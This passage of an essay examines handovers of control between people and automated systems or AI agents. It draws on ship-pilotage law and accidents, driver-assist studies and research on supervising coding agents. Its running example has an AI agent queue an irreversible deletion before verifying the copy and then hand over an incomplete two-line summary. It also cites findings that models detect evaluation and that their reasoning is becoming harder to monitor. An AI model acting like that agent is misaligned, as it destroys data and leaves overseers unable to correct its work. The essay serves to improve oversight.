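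A timeout transfers control because someone did not answer. Suppose an agent asks for approval and the request expires after ten minutes. If the software cancels the action, the work stops and nobody is directing it. If the software goes ahead, it treats silence as approval, and an agent that needed approval for each step is now acting unsupervised, although the overseer never chose this. If the action can't be reversed, the software should treat silence as refusal.

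Control can also pass by accident. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of cars that can steer and control their speed but still need a driver ready to take over. One said he usually took control by accident, when he tapped the brake by reflex going into a corner and the system switched off. He also had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show he was there, but if he flinched and gripped it, control passed to him: "Oh, I didn't want it." Another driver said that barely touching the brake pedal was enough to take control.

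The same drivers described the car giving up control abruptly, often where driving was hardest. One said that when lane markings disappeared at roadworks, the car would just be like "nope, your turn". Another said it handed back control on sharp bends in country roads. But one driver saw a clear cause, saying that the car only ever disengaged when it lacked the input it needed. With 16 volunteers, 12 of them Tesla owners, the study cannot show how common any of this is. It does show how a designer can cause accidental transfers by using one movement for two purposes, since drivers held the wheel to prove they were attentive and took over the car if they held it slightly harder.

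An engineer might similarly stop an agent by pressing a key meant for another window. The driver feels the car change, but the engineer may not notice anything and could go to lunch believing that the agent is still working. An engineer who resumes an agent by accident could also leave believing that it is still stopped.

### A rule for deciding when to switch

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives a rule for timing transfers of control to minimize total cost. The rule is for systems, such as remotely operated robots, in which either a person or an automatic controller has control at each moment, but never both. It assumes that the person and the controller share the goal of minimizing total cost.

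Each step of the task has a running cost, such as error or energy used, which depends on who has control. The expected costs from the next step onwards add up to V<sub>H</sub> if the person has control at that step and V<sub>A</sub> if the agent does. The difference, D = V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>H</sub>, is how much putting the person in control would reduce the expected total. Acting to switch also has a cost, which is h for the person (mental effort, the shift of attention and the risk of the transition) and a for the agent.

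The remaining quantity, p, is the person's propensity to override, meaning the probability that they actually take control when the agent has not requested it. They may fail to do so because they are tired or too trusting, and in the model a failed attempt still incurs the penalty h. If the agent also requests the switch, the transfer is certain.

While the agent has control, there are three possible outcomes:

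- The agent keeps control, at a cost of V<sub>A</sub>.
- The person overrides, at an expected cost of h + pV<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p)V<sub>A</sub>.
- They make an agreed handoff, at a cost of V<sub>H</sub> + h + a.

The rule selects the outcome with the lowest cost. Comparing the first two outcomes shows that an override is worthwhile once D reaches h/p. An agreed handoff has a lower cost than an override once D exceeds a/(1 − p).

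Suppose h is 3, a is 2, p is 0.75 and the future cost under the person is 10. The thresholds for D are then 3/0.75 = 4 and 2/0.25 = 8.

| Future cost under the agent | Saving from switching (D) | Agent keeps control | Person overrides | Agreed handoff | Cheapest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 13 | 13.75 | 15 | Agent keeps control |
| 16 | 6 | 16 | 14.5 | 15 | Person overrides |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 15.5 | 15 | Agreed handoff |

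In the bottom row, the switch matters so much that making it certain is worth the agent's cost of 2. In the middle row, a three-in-four chance of switching is enough.

Overriding can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. With a less attentive person, say with p at 0.5, the agent should keep control until the saving exceeds 5, the two switching costs combined, and then ask for an agreed handoff. A designer who knows that the overseer rarely intervenes should therefore build an agent that asks for a handoff, instead of relying on the overseer to step in. When the person has control, the agent can take over only if both agree, which is worthwhile only if the agent would save more than h + a.

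Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule in a simulation of a small drone descending to a set height. Its average total cost was 40.5, 6% lower than leaving the simulated human in control throughout (43.2) and 11% lower than leaving the automatic controller in control (45.6). A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far off target, had the highest cost, at 55.3. Bringing in a person whenever performance looks poor may therefore be worse than never switching, if each switch adds to the cost and the person may not respond. However, no people took part in the test. The "human" was a second controller with different settings, and the researchers chose the values of p themselves.

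For practical use, they suggest estimating p from records as the share of occasions when the person overrode an agent that had not asked for help. This could mislead, because a low share may mean that the person is inattentive or that the agent rarely needs overriding. In *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version of the work, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) acknowledged that nobody can measure p directly and that it may vary with time and circumstances. They suspected that p falls below 1 because the person and the agent want slightly different things, which conflicts with the assumption that the two share a goal.

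For the database case, the model's more serious omission is information. It assumes that the person who takes control performs at their best from the next step. A designer could add some of the harm from a bad briefing to h, but the rule does not distinguish a person who has read the logs from one who has read two lines. It also does not separately account for actions the agent has already queued. Even if the rule correctly gives an engineer control at minute 40, 60,000 records could still be lost.

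### How long the receiver needs

The time budget is the time between a call for help and the moment when it is too late to act. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), were interested in ships that sail themselves, so they asked 47 masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They reasoned that a master resting in a cabin is in much the same position as a person whom such a ship might call, because from the master's point of view the ship has been running on its own.

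On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Some said they needed as long as ten minutes in an emergency and thirty for a routine call. More experienced masters did not give shorter times. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a ship doing 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

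Masters reported needing an average of 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 for the most stressful call they could remember. This average margin of five minutes does not ensure that a master who needs ten minutes will have enough time. The figures come from memory and a small sample. They also include the walk to the bridge, which somebody already at a desk would not need. Wróbel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people already in the control room need about 20 seconds or more.

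In the most stressful cases in the survey, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic alarms and messages. Eleven found the alarms ineffective, but only one found the officer's handover ineffective. An officer can answer a question or mention something that no alarm covers. An AI agent can do this too, but only if the person asks and the agent has kept track of what it did.

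The engineer in the database case took 90 seconds, which may have been too short to understand the problem. There was no need to hurry because the deletion, unlike a ship drifting towards a bank, would have stayed in the queue until somebody released it. The engineer may have had hours to decide without knowing it.

### What the two-line summary should have contained

A complete handover at minute 40 would have given the engineer the following:

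- The agent had stopped and would start nothing new, and the engineer would have the conduct from the moment of confirming.
- About 1,940,000 of the two million records were confirmed in the new database, and about 60,000 were not.
- The deletion of the old copy was already in the queue. Releasing the queue would run it, and nobody could undo it.
- The agent had queued the deletion before checking that the new copy was complete.
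- Any other command still running on either database would continue, or there were none.
- The agent did not know why the copies differed, or which of its earlier checks the engineer could still rely on.
- The queue could safely wait, and if there was a deadline, when it was.
- The safest next step was to take the deletion out of the queue and then look for the missing records.

This won't all fit in two lines, but the most urgent part will. The agent could have put the rest below and started with what was about to happen, as a bridge crew starts with the heading and speed: "The new copy is missing about 60,000 records. Releasing the queue will permanently delete the old copy." To accept control, the engineer should have had to state what would happen to the queued deletion, because a click on "accept" would have shown only that the message had arrived.

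## Situational awareness: what each party must know

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, three levels that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). A person can reach one level and miss the next. The master of the Algoma Verity saw that his ship was outside the channel and knew that the water there was deep enough, but apparently did not foresee in time where the ship was going. In the database case, an engineer who can state what will happen to the queued deletion has situational awareness. The engineer could perceive a mismatch from two lines of summary, but without knowing about the queued deletion, could not understand why the mismatch mattered or foresee what releasing the queue would do.

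Researchers who study language models also use "situational awareness" in a sense separate from awareness of the task. In *AI Awareness* (2025), the term includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use.

Awareness can also be individual or shared. Shared awareness requires people whose decisions depend on the same facts to understand those facts in the same way. They don't all need to know everything, since a helmsman can steer without knowing the tides. In May 1991 the bulk carrier Malinska ran aground south-southwest of Kingston, Ontario. The pilot and the second mate had each worked out the ship's position, but neither had told the other. Comparing positions might have shown them that something was wrong.

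### The Canadian study of 1995

The Malinska is one of the cases in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's 1995 study of pilots and ships' officers. The study began with 273 accidents and lesser incidents in Canadian pilotage waters between February 1981 and May 1992, all on ships that a pilot was directing. In 95 of them the ship struck a stationary object, and in 88 it ran aground and stuck. Another 43 were collisions between moving vessels, 46 were light contacts, and one was a sinking.

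For each occurrence, the board identified the most significant contributing factor. It classed 200 of the 273 as involving human factors. In 84 of these (42%), the pilot and master had misunderstood each other, the pilot or the officer of the watch had not paid attention, or the pilot and the officer had not communicated. In another 91, the main factor was misjudgement by the pilot or master.

Counting only one factor per accident probably understates how often poor awareness played a part, because a misjudgement may go uncorrected when nobody else is following the ship closely. In May 1991 the pilot of the tanker Irving Nordic ordered a turn too early, believing the ship was further down the St. Lawrence than it was, and the tanker struck the bottom. The helmsman did not mention that he was having trouble holding the course, and the officer of the watch was not tracking the ship precisely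 enough to catch the error. Less than two months later the bulk carrier Halifax grounded in the same area after another early turn. Its officer of the watch heard the pilot report the ship's position by radio, which was the information he needed, but he only wrote down the time and did not plot the position on the chart or work out what it meant.

The board then sent a questionnaire to 1,300 pilots, masters and ships' officers and received 324 responses, 130 from pilots, 142 from masters and 52 from officers. Each of the twenty questions began "In my experience", to discourage people from reciting the rules. The investigators followed up with 34 interviews. More than 80% of each group said that communication on the bridge was always or often effective, but the groups disagreed on more specific questions.

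| What respondents reported | Masters | Officers | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master or officer always tells the pilot how the ship manoeuvres | 75% | 71% | 19% |
| The pilot always gives information on local conditions | 26% | 31% | 64% |
| The pilot always or often explains the manoeuvring plan | 49% | 58% | 79% |
| Informative handover briefings always or often take place | 77% | 90% | 40% |
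| The officer of the watch always or often monitors the ship's movements | 95% | 96% | About 50% |
| The officer always or often asks when unsure of the pilot's intentions | 76% | Over 90% | 39% |
| Officers are at least sometimes reluctant to question a pilot's decision | 92% | 77% | 79% |

(The 77% for reluctant officers comes from the board's tabulated answers. Its text gives 81%.)

The people responsible for providing information thought they provided it more often than the recipients thought they did. In the interviews, each side said it had assumed the other already knew, or would ask. Pilots thought masters who visited regularly knew the waters, and Canadian shipowners thought pilots knew their ships. Waiting to be asked is unreliable when most officers admit some reluctance to question a pilot. Yet over 90% of officers said they usually asked when unsure. These answers could both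 be true if officers were willing to ask what a pilot intended but not to suggest that he was wrong.

Both sides in the disagreement about monitoring may have described it accurately. The board suggested that officers might have been plotting the ship's position without telling the pilot, who would then have felt alone. An officer who does this knows where the ship is, but the pilot doesn't benefit until the officer speaks.

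The survey has serious weaknesses. Three-quarters of the people who received the questionnaire did not return it, and those with a grievance may have been keener to answer. The board argued that more replies would change the results appreciably only if they were extreme, but this does not address who chose to reply. Few replies came from the west coast. The answers are also self-reports, and people tend to describe their own conduct favorably. The survey did not pair pilots with officers from the same voyage, so a pilot may have been thinking of foreign crews quite unlike the officers who answered. The accident figures cannot show how much poor communication raises the risk, because the study did not examine uneventful trips. The mismatch remains despite these weaknesses, because even if both sides flattered themselves, they held incompatible beliefs about how much the other had been told.

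### Thirty years of recommendations

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended training in bridge resource management, which means using everyone and everything on the bridge to navigate safely. It covers briefings, clear communication and an atmosphere in which anyone can question an assumption. Canada's transport department accepted the idea in 1996. In March 2026 the board rated the department's response as unsatisfactory both on training for new officers (*TSB Recommendation M95-09*) and on proof of these skills when certificates are renewed (*TSB Recommendation M95-10*, 1995). Both files are still open.

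Since January 2017, however, a new certificate has required a course that includes bridge resource management. Officers who renew an old certificate can rely on experience instead. By December 2021 some 1,949 had done so, while 1,403 had received new certificates. The board objected in 2022 that time on a bridge team does not necessarily teach good teamwork, and pointed to several accidents since 1995. The department first expected to publish draft regulations in 2015, but its latest target was spring 2026.

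In its summary of the study, the board now says that "most" of the 273 occurrences involved misunderstanding, inattention or lack of communication. The study's figure was 84 of 200, or 42%, which is less than half.

More recently, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined ships that people supervise from shore. Their *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* found that unsafe actions by the human controllers were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. In both, someone has to understand the situation quickly. They propose a display that adjusts to the operator's condition and explains the software's choices, with realistic simulators for practice. This framework is drawn from a review, so its effect on real crews is still unknown.

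### A bridge team that heard the distraction

On the afternoon of 19 July 2024, the bulk carrier Yangze 7 was heading up the Houston Ship Channel with a pilot directing it when it hit the towing vessel Miss Peggy from behind. The Miss Peggy, which had been going the same way, capsized and sank with five people aboard, one of whom died.

The pilot had been on a private phone call for 39 minutes with another pilot, who was directing a different ship. The call ended two minutes and 16 seconds before the collision, according to NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026). The first pilot never detected the towing vessel, the Miss Peggy. The bridge team did not see it until it was less than a ship's length ahead, and the Miss Peggy's captain did not notice the much larger ship coming up behind.

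The bridge team could hear the pilot's calls. According to NTSB's *Collision of Bulk Carrier Yangze 7 and Towing Vessel Miss Peggy*, at least one of them knew that the calls had nothing to do with the ship, but nobody objected. Whether or not they had a duty to object, they had good evidence that the person directing the ship was not paying full attention. They should have concluded that their own lookout was now more important, but apparently they did not.

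The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the pilot, the bridge team and the towing vessel's captain lost situation awareness because they failed to keep a proper lookout. It also criticised the Houston pilots' association for having no rule against private calls, which had probably let them become normal. The pilot had more than two minutes after hanging up and still did not see the vessel ahead, so ending the call was not enough to restore his awareness of the situation. Someone returning to an AI agent's work after a meeting has the same difficulty.

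### How well people follow an agent's work

A person overseeing an AI agent relies mostly on text, and there is too much of it to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing about 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Showing people more of an agent's reasoning may not help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a finding that wordy reasoning traces can make people perform worse and leave them unable to judge how well they are doing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

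*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people miss defects in a coding agent's work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

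Most of them did try to check the work. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced all 71 cases through such steps:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
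| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by reading and editing the code directly. The largest group of failures came early, among people who looked busy but never brought up on screen the fact that pointed to the defect. In five cases the fact was on the screen and the person did not recognise it, much as the officer on the Halifax heard the position and did not plot it.

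Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The overall miss rate of 60% can't be generalized to all agents' errors because it depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8% of one kind and 75% of another. The more transferable finding is that participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

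An engineer can also produce good code with an agent but understand it poorly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only high-level help with syntax. Compared with the chatbot users, the agent users finished the first task more accurately but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code, and they did not do much better when they had to extend it without the agent. An engineer who has supervised an agent throughout a project may therefore be less ready to take over than the quality of the work suggests.

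*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people become less able to supervise an agent over time, because supervising it gives them less practice in the skills they need to do so. It is a position paper that relies partly on research into older automation, and there is still little long-term evidence on agents. But the paper is right that a rule requiring a person to review an agent's work does little if nobody checks whether that person still has the skills to review it.

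Better displays solve part of the problem. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, had 16 developers run several agents at once, with and without a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and which ones needed attention. The developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the dashboard, and reported better awareness and recovering context more easily. They did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. Knowing that an agent is stuck helps an overseer decide where to look, but correcting it requires knowing what it has done. The developers did not have to review or merge the code, so the gain in speed is little evidence of whether they understood it.

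### Coming back after time away

Software that keeps an agent running while its overseer is in a meeting cannot keep the overseer up to date on the work. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) divides the problem of returning into three parts: keeping the process alive, finding the right piece of work again, and recovering its context. In the paper's example, an agent has to preserve line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet. An hour later it reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. The person can easily find the agent's window, but also has to remember that the request had two parts.

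Recovering from an interruption takes longer than people may expect. Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite a study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions in which programmers rarely began editing again within a minute. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after an interruption to a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. These figures are for interruptions to a programmer's own work. Recovery probably takes longer when an agent has carried on in the meantime, because the person must also learn what changed. By comparison, the engineer in the database case took 90 seconds.

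Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose giving each piece of work a fixed place, such as a room in the game Minecraft, hoping that returning there will remind the person what they meant to do. They have planned an experiment but have no results yet, and they acknowledge that a familiar place might make people feel they understand work they have not checked. Their standard for a successful return is useful whether or not the rooms help. The person must be able to state the original goal, explain what changed and give a suitable next instruction. The last two come close to Endsley's second and third levels, and they are much harder to fake than a click on "accept".

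Agents can also lack a good understanding of the situation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed had lost progress when an agent's context, the information it was working from, unexpectedly reset. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through 75 tasks and had other agents take over. The median number of steps was 20 to 59% lower for successors that received notes or a log of the earlier work than for those that received only the files. The effect on whether they solved the task was smaller and varied with the model. Much of the harm from a bad handover is therefore the extra work an agent must do to find things out again, provided that it does look.

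*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. In about a third of the runs, an agent detected the problem, but the response never removed the error. The study used AI tools to annotate the runs, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The pattern still resembles the case of the Irving Nordic, whose helmsman knew about the steering trouble and did not tell the pilot.

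An agent also needs to know whether anyone is monitoring its work and what that person has changed by hand. The crew of the Yangze 7 could hear that the pilot was distracted. An agent may get no such sign, and if it assumes that somebody is watching, it may rely on a check that isn't happening.

### Should control follow the better picture?

Many errors come from acting on a poor understanding of the situation, which is a reason to give control to whoever understands it best. Pilotage applies a version of this idea, since a pilot directs the ship because of local knowledge. But the law decides in advance, by area, when a pilot will direct the ship, rather than having the pilot and master compare what they know before every turn.

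*World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes making the comparison continuously in terminals and warehouses where a central computer directs self-driving vehicles. The computer has a picture of the whole site that may be out of date, while each vehicle has a fresh picture of its own surroundings. Whether the computer or the vehicle decides depends on how good the computer's picture is and how much it can observe of the equipment the vehicle is approaching.

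| | Equipment easy to observe | Equipment hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Central picture good** | The central computer decides | The vehicle decides on the final approach, then reports back |
| **Central picture poor** | The vehicle trusts its own sensors and must raise a flag | The vehicle halts, escalates and waits for clearance |

Control passes to the vehicle when, for instance, it comes within a set distance, its sensors disagree with the central computer's picture by more than a set amount, or the last central update is too old. The receiving side must acknowledge each transfer. In the simulated test, the central computer sent two vehicles to the same transfer point because its picture wrongly showed that the point was ready. Under fixed central control, both vehicles committed and were deadlocked after 12 seconds. Under the new rule, the first vehicle took over at seven seconds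 and corrected the central picture. The computer held the second vehicle back, and both vehicles finished.

The proposal is useful because it replaces a vague appeal to "whoever knows best" with conditions that software can measure, and because it corrects the poorer picture of the situation as well as moving control. Markaj and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it in only one scenario, with two vehicles and thresholds that they set by hand. All the transfers were between pieces of software, so the test does not cover a person who needs ten minutes to recover the context.

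It also relies on a separate program, the mediator, to decide whose picture of the situation counts, and Markaj and colleagues assume that this program is reliable. The mediator cannot check directly which picture is true, so it uses the age of the data, the distance and the size of any disagreement as substitutes. These work fairly well for a vehicle approaching a machine, because the closer sensor is usually right, but less well for a person and an agent. The agent has read every log entry from the last minute, but the engineer may know that one customer's records follow an unusual format, which can matter more than having the latest data.

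On a ship, the master comes closest to being a mediator but is also one of the parties. On the Lake Anina, the master knew the ship better and the pilot knew the river better, and the turn required both kinds of knowledge. The master trusted his own understanding, and the ship grounded. Letting people judge for themselves would be no safer with agents, since Dissanayake's participants were so confident about the defects they had missed.

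An overseer who correctly spots an error may still not know whether the agent will correct it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents carrying out tasks on a computer recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without help, often within a few steps. Taking over at every error would interrupt many agents that were about to correct themselves. That is a reason to wait only if the next step is reversible. An agent cannot recover from deleting the only copy of a file, and the agents in the study failed to recover from almost half of their errors.

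It is therefore usually better to share information than to hand over control. If the pilot knows the river and the master knows the ship, the master can tell the pilot how the ship turns, and the pilot can then make the turn knowing both. Control should change hands when there is no time to share the information, or when the person in control cannot use it. The parties need to agree on those conditions beforehand, because they are hard to judge during a disagreement.

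### When both pictures are poor

The logistics proposal is to halt when both parties have a poor picture of the situation. This suits a warehouse vehicle better than a ship, which may drift onto a bank while everyone waits for clearance. Even where stopping is safe, somebody must first recognise that both pictures are poor. When the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 grounded off Martha's Vineyard in 1992, both the master and the pilot had underestimated how much lower the ship would sit in the water at 25 knots. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites the American investigators' conclusion that the accident would probably not have happened if the two men had discussed the course. Neither had reason to think his picture was poor, so a rule based on how sure they felt would not have stopped the ship.

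An unexplained disagreement is a better signal to pause than doubt, because it can exist even when everyone feels sure. At minute 40 the agent knew that the two copies did not match but not why, and the engineer knew even less. Comparing what each of them knew to decide who should control the queue would have been pointless, since neither could say where the missing records were. The mismatch was enough reason to hold the deletion until one of them could locate the records.

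## The right and the duty to step in

In the database case, anyone who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to hold the deletion. A master who thinks a pilot is making a mistake is in a harder position, because the ship keeps moving and the pilot usually knows the river better. Since the nineteenth century, courts have let masters speak up freely but have required strong grounds for taking the conduct of the ship away from a pilot.

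### When a master may displace a pilot

The English admiralty judge Stephen Lushington gave the usual version of the rule in *The Argo* (1857). In the passage Quick quotes, a master may interfere only if the pilot is drunk or manifestly incapable, if the pilot does not foresee a danger, or in cases of "great necessity".

Unforeseen danger is the hardest of these to apply. Suppose a master warns the pilot about a sandbank and the pilot answers that there is enough water. A court could call the danger unforeseen, since the pilot still does not expect to hit anything. It could also treat the answer as the kind of judgement that pilots are there to make.

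American courts adopted much the same rule. In *The Oregon* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a collision on the Columbia River. The steamship Oregon was heading downriver at about 15 miles an hour, at one in the morning, with a pilot on the bridge. He mistook the anchor light of a sailing ship, the Clan Mackenzie, for a light on the shore and steered towards it. The collision sank the Clan Mackenzie and killed two of its crew. The only other people on duty on the Oregon's deck were a helmsman and one lookout. The pilot and the lookout saw the Clan Mackenzie when it was 300 feet away, which left them about 14 seconds at that speed. The lower court had found that the anchor light should have been recognisable from at least a quarter of a mile, or about a minute, away.

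The Supreme Court accepted that a master may advise a pilot and may displace one who is drunk or manifestly incompetent. It was also dissatisfied with this master for leaving the pilot in sole charge, because a master must still make sure that enough people are on watch and paying attention. Like a master who is not on deck, an overseer who is in a meeting while an agent works cannot step in.

In *The Brimanger* (1933), the Supreme Court of Washington State said a ship's master had the right to displace an obviously incompetent or drunk pilot, but a duty to do so only if the pilot was making an obvious mistake. In *Union Shipping v. United States* (1942), Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, said there were occasions when a master "must interfere and even displace" the pilot.

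According to Quick, a master who displaces a pilot must ask for another pilot, or settle the matter with the one on board, before going any further.

### Why the bar is so high

In *The Peerless* (1860), Lushington warned that encouraging masters to interfere with pilots would create "a double authority on board", which he called "the parent of all confusion". He would allow interference only in urgent cases, such as when the pilot was drunk or was steering towards certain destruction. The *Claude A. Desgagnes* accident suggests that he was right to worry, since the master and pilot both gave orders to the helmsman for several minutes before the ship hit the lock wall.

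Lushington was also concerned about shipowners' liability. Shipowners in England were then not liable for a compulsory pilot's mistakes if the pilot alone was at fault. In a passage from his judgment in *The Maria*, which appears in the U.S. Circuit Court's *Homer Ramsdell Transp. Co. v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique* (1894), he thought that interfering masters would put this protection at risk. Quick explains that an international convention of 1910, and the national laws that followed, ended the exemption. Owners now have less reason to want masters to stay silent, but it is still just as dangerous for two people to give helm orders.

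### How much a master has to do

The Homer Ramsdell case began on the morning of 10 December 1892, when the steamship La Bretagne backed out of its berth in New York to leave for Le Havre. A tug pushed its stern upstream, and the pilot ordered full speed ahead to complete the turn. Near the middle of the river the ship stopped turning, probably because the incoming tide had caught its bottom. The master suggested stopping, but the pilot thought there was still room and waited a little before ordering the ship to slow, stop and go full astern. The ship ran into a pier.

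William Choate, the referee who tried the case, found the pilot negligent because a pilot should know the tides. He found no fault with the master, since even a master who believes that the pilot is running into danger "may do his whole duty by pointing out" the danger and leaving the responsibility with the pilot. The dispute over who should pay reached the US Supreme Court in 1901.

The master had been right about the danger, but Choate reasoned that the ship had to take a pilot because pilots know the currents better than masters do, and the two men had disagreed about a current. This is a good reason to defer to a pilot on tides, but a weaker one when the master can judge the danger just as well, for example because the ship has started to vibrate over shallow ground. A referee's opinion in a trial court is also fairly modest authority, although the older judgments Choate quoted support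 it.

In one of them, *The Lochlibo*, Lushington held that a master interferes if he bypasses the pilot and calls out an order to the helmsman, but not if he consults the pilot or tells him that what he is doing is wrong and that something else would probably work better. In another, *Camp v. The Marcellus*, Justice Clifford wrote that a master "should not remain silent" when he sees an obvious mistake that is certain to cause a collision.

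The container ship Ever Forward ran aground in Chesapeake Bay in March 2022 after its pilot, who had been using his phone, missed a turn. The US Coast Guard took the view that every member of the bridge team must intervene against an unsafe action. If this meant taking the helm, any junior officer could overrule the pilot, which would create the double authority that Lushington feared. It makes more sense as a duty to speak up. Even then it is broader than the duty in the court rulings, because it covers everyone on the bridge and applies before the mistake is self-evident. Most officers in the Canadian survey admitted some reluctance to question a pilot, so many would find this duty hard to carry out.

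### Query, warning, challenge and takeover

A person can step in by asking a question, stating a danger, demanding a particular action or taking control.

| Step | On a ship | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "Do you mean to stay outside the channel?" | "Why is the deletion already in the queue?" |
| Warning | "We are heading into shallow water." | "The new copy is incomplete." |
| Challenge | "Come to port now, or I will take the conn." | "Take the deletion out of the queue before you do anything else, or I will stop you." |
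| Takeover | "I am taking control." | The person stops the agent and directs the work |

A query takes seconds and may reveal a good reason for what looked like a mistake. Warnings and challenges both leave the decision with the pilot, but in a challenge the master states the action the pilot should take and what will follow if the pilot does not take it. A challenge therefore works only if the master is prepared to take over. The later steps need stronger reasons because they do more harm if the master is wrong. The master does not have to go through the steps in order, and should take over immediately if the pilot is unconscious.

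### The Algoma Verity, minute by minute

The NTSB's timeline of the Algoma Verity shows which of these steps the master took, and when. The second pilot boarded at about 17:42, and the first left the bridge at 17:45. About a minute later the ship was just outside the channel, and the master noticed but said nothing. The ship left the channel again at 17:58, and again he said nothing. At 17:59 the pilot asked him for the ship's particulars, and the master referred him to the pilot card that the crew had prepared for the first pilot.

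This would have been a natural moment to ask how deep the water was further on. The latest survey showed depths of only 35 feet along the ship's later track. The predicted tide of 3.6 feet would have raised that to 38.6 feet, about an inch more than the 38.5 feet the ship needed to float. A moving ship also sinks lower in shallow water, an effect called squat, and the actual tide was only 1.7 feet. But the NTSB does not know whether an early question would have changed the pilot's mind. He was deliberately keeping to that side, with some reason, because docks on the other side of the river came within 150 feet of the channel.

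| Time | Ship | Master and pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:16 | Passes through the Benjamin Franklin Bridge, bow 140 feet outside the channel | The master has not mentioned the ship's position |
| 18:12:57 | Losing speed, after a rumble and a jerk | The master remarks on the speed, and the pilot asks about the engine |
| 18:13:56 | More than 300 feet outside the channel | The master says they are out of the channel, and the pilot replies that it "shouldn't be that bad" there |
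| 18:14:26 | Stops moving forward | The master says they are aground |
| 18:17:17 | A tug is pushing on the bow | The master asks to stop the engine, and the pilot orders it four seconds later |
| 18:18:02 | Moving sideways towards the channel | The master says they are "way out of the channel", and the pilot thinks the ship will come around |
| 18:19:25 | Starts moving forward, 310 feet outside the channel | The pilot orders the rudder to midships |
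| 18:22:53 | Parallel to the channel at 4 knots, 250 feet outside it | The pilot orders a steady course |
| 18:25:00 | Over 5 knots | The master says they are still outside, and the pilot says they are coming back in |
| 18:26:21 | About 6 knots | The master repeats that they are to the right of the channel, and the pilot gives the same answer |
| 18:26:59 | 6.4 knots | The master points out a channel buoy almost dead ahead, and the pilot says they will be fine |
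| 18:27:39 | 6.5 knots, vibrating | The master says repeatedly that the ship must come to port, and the pilot says he is running out of room |
| 18:28:12 | Air rushes out of the tank vents | The master is about to take the conn |
| 18:29:00 | Hard aground | The master moves the engine control to stop |

The master first mentioned the channel only 30 seconds before the ship stopped. After that, he mostly warned the pilot indirectly, by remarking on the ship's position, and the pilot reassured him. The pilot acted almost at once on the master's one direct request, to stop the engine. This suggests that the pilot might have responded to other clear requests, though it was only one exchange and the ship was already aground.

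A takeover at the buoy warning would probably have come too late to do much good. The sound of rushing air came 73 seconds after the warning. At 6.4 knots, the ship would cover about 790 feet in that time, not much more than its length of 623 feet. It had begun to slow by 56 seconds after the warning, so it had probably touched bottom by then.

The master had a much better opportunity between 18:14 and 18:19, when the ship was not moving forward and had a tug alongside. For over a minute of that time, the engine was off at his request. He could have refused to let it start again until the two of them had agreed how to get back into the channel. That would have counted as a challenge, and if it had worked, he would not have needed to take over.

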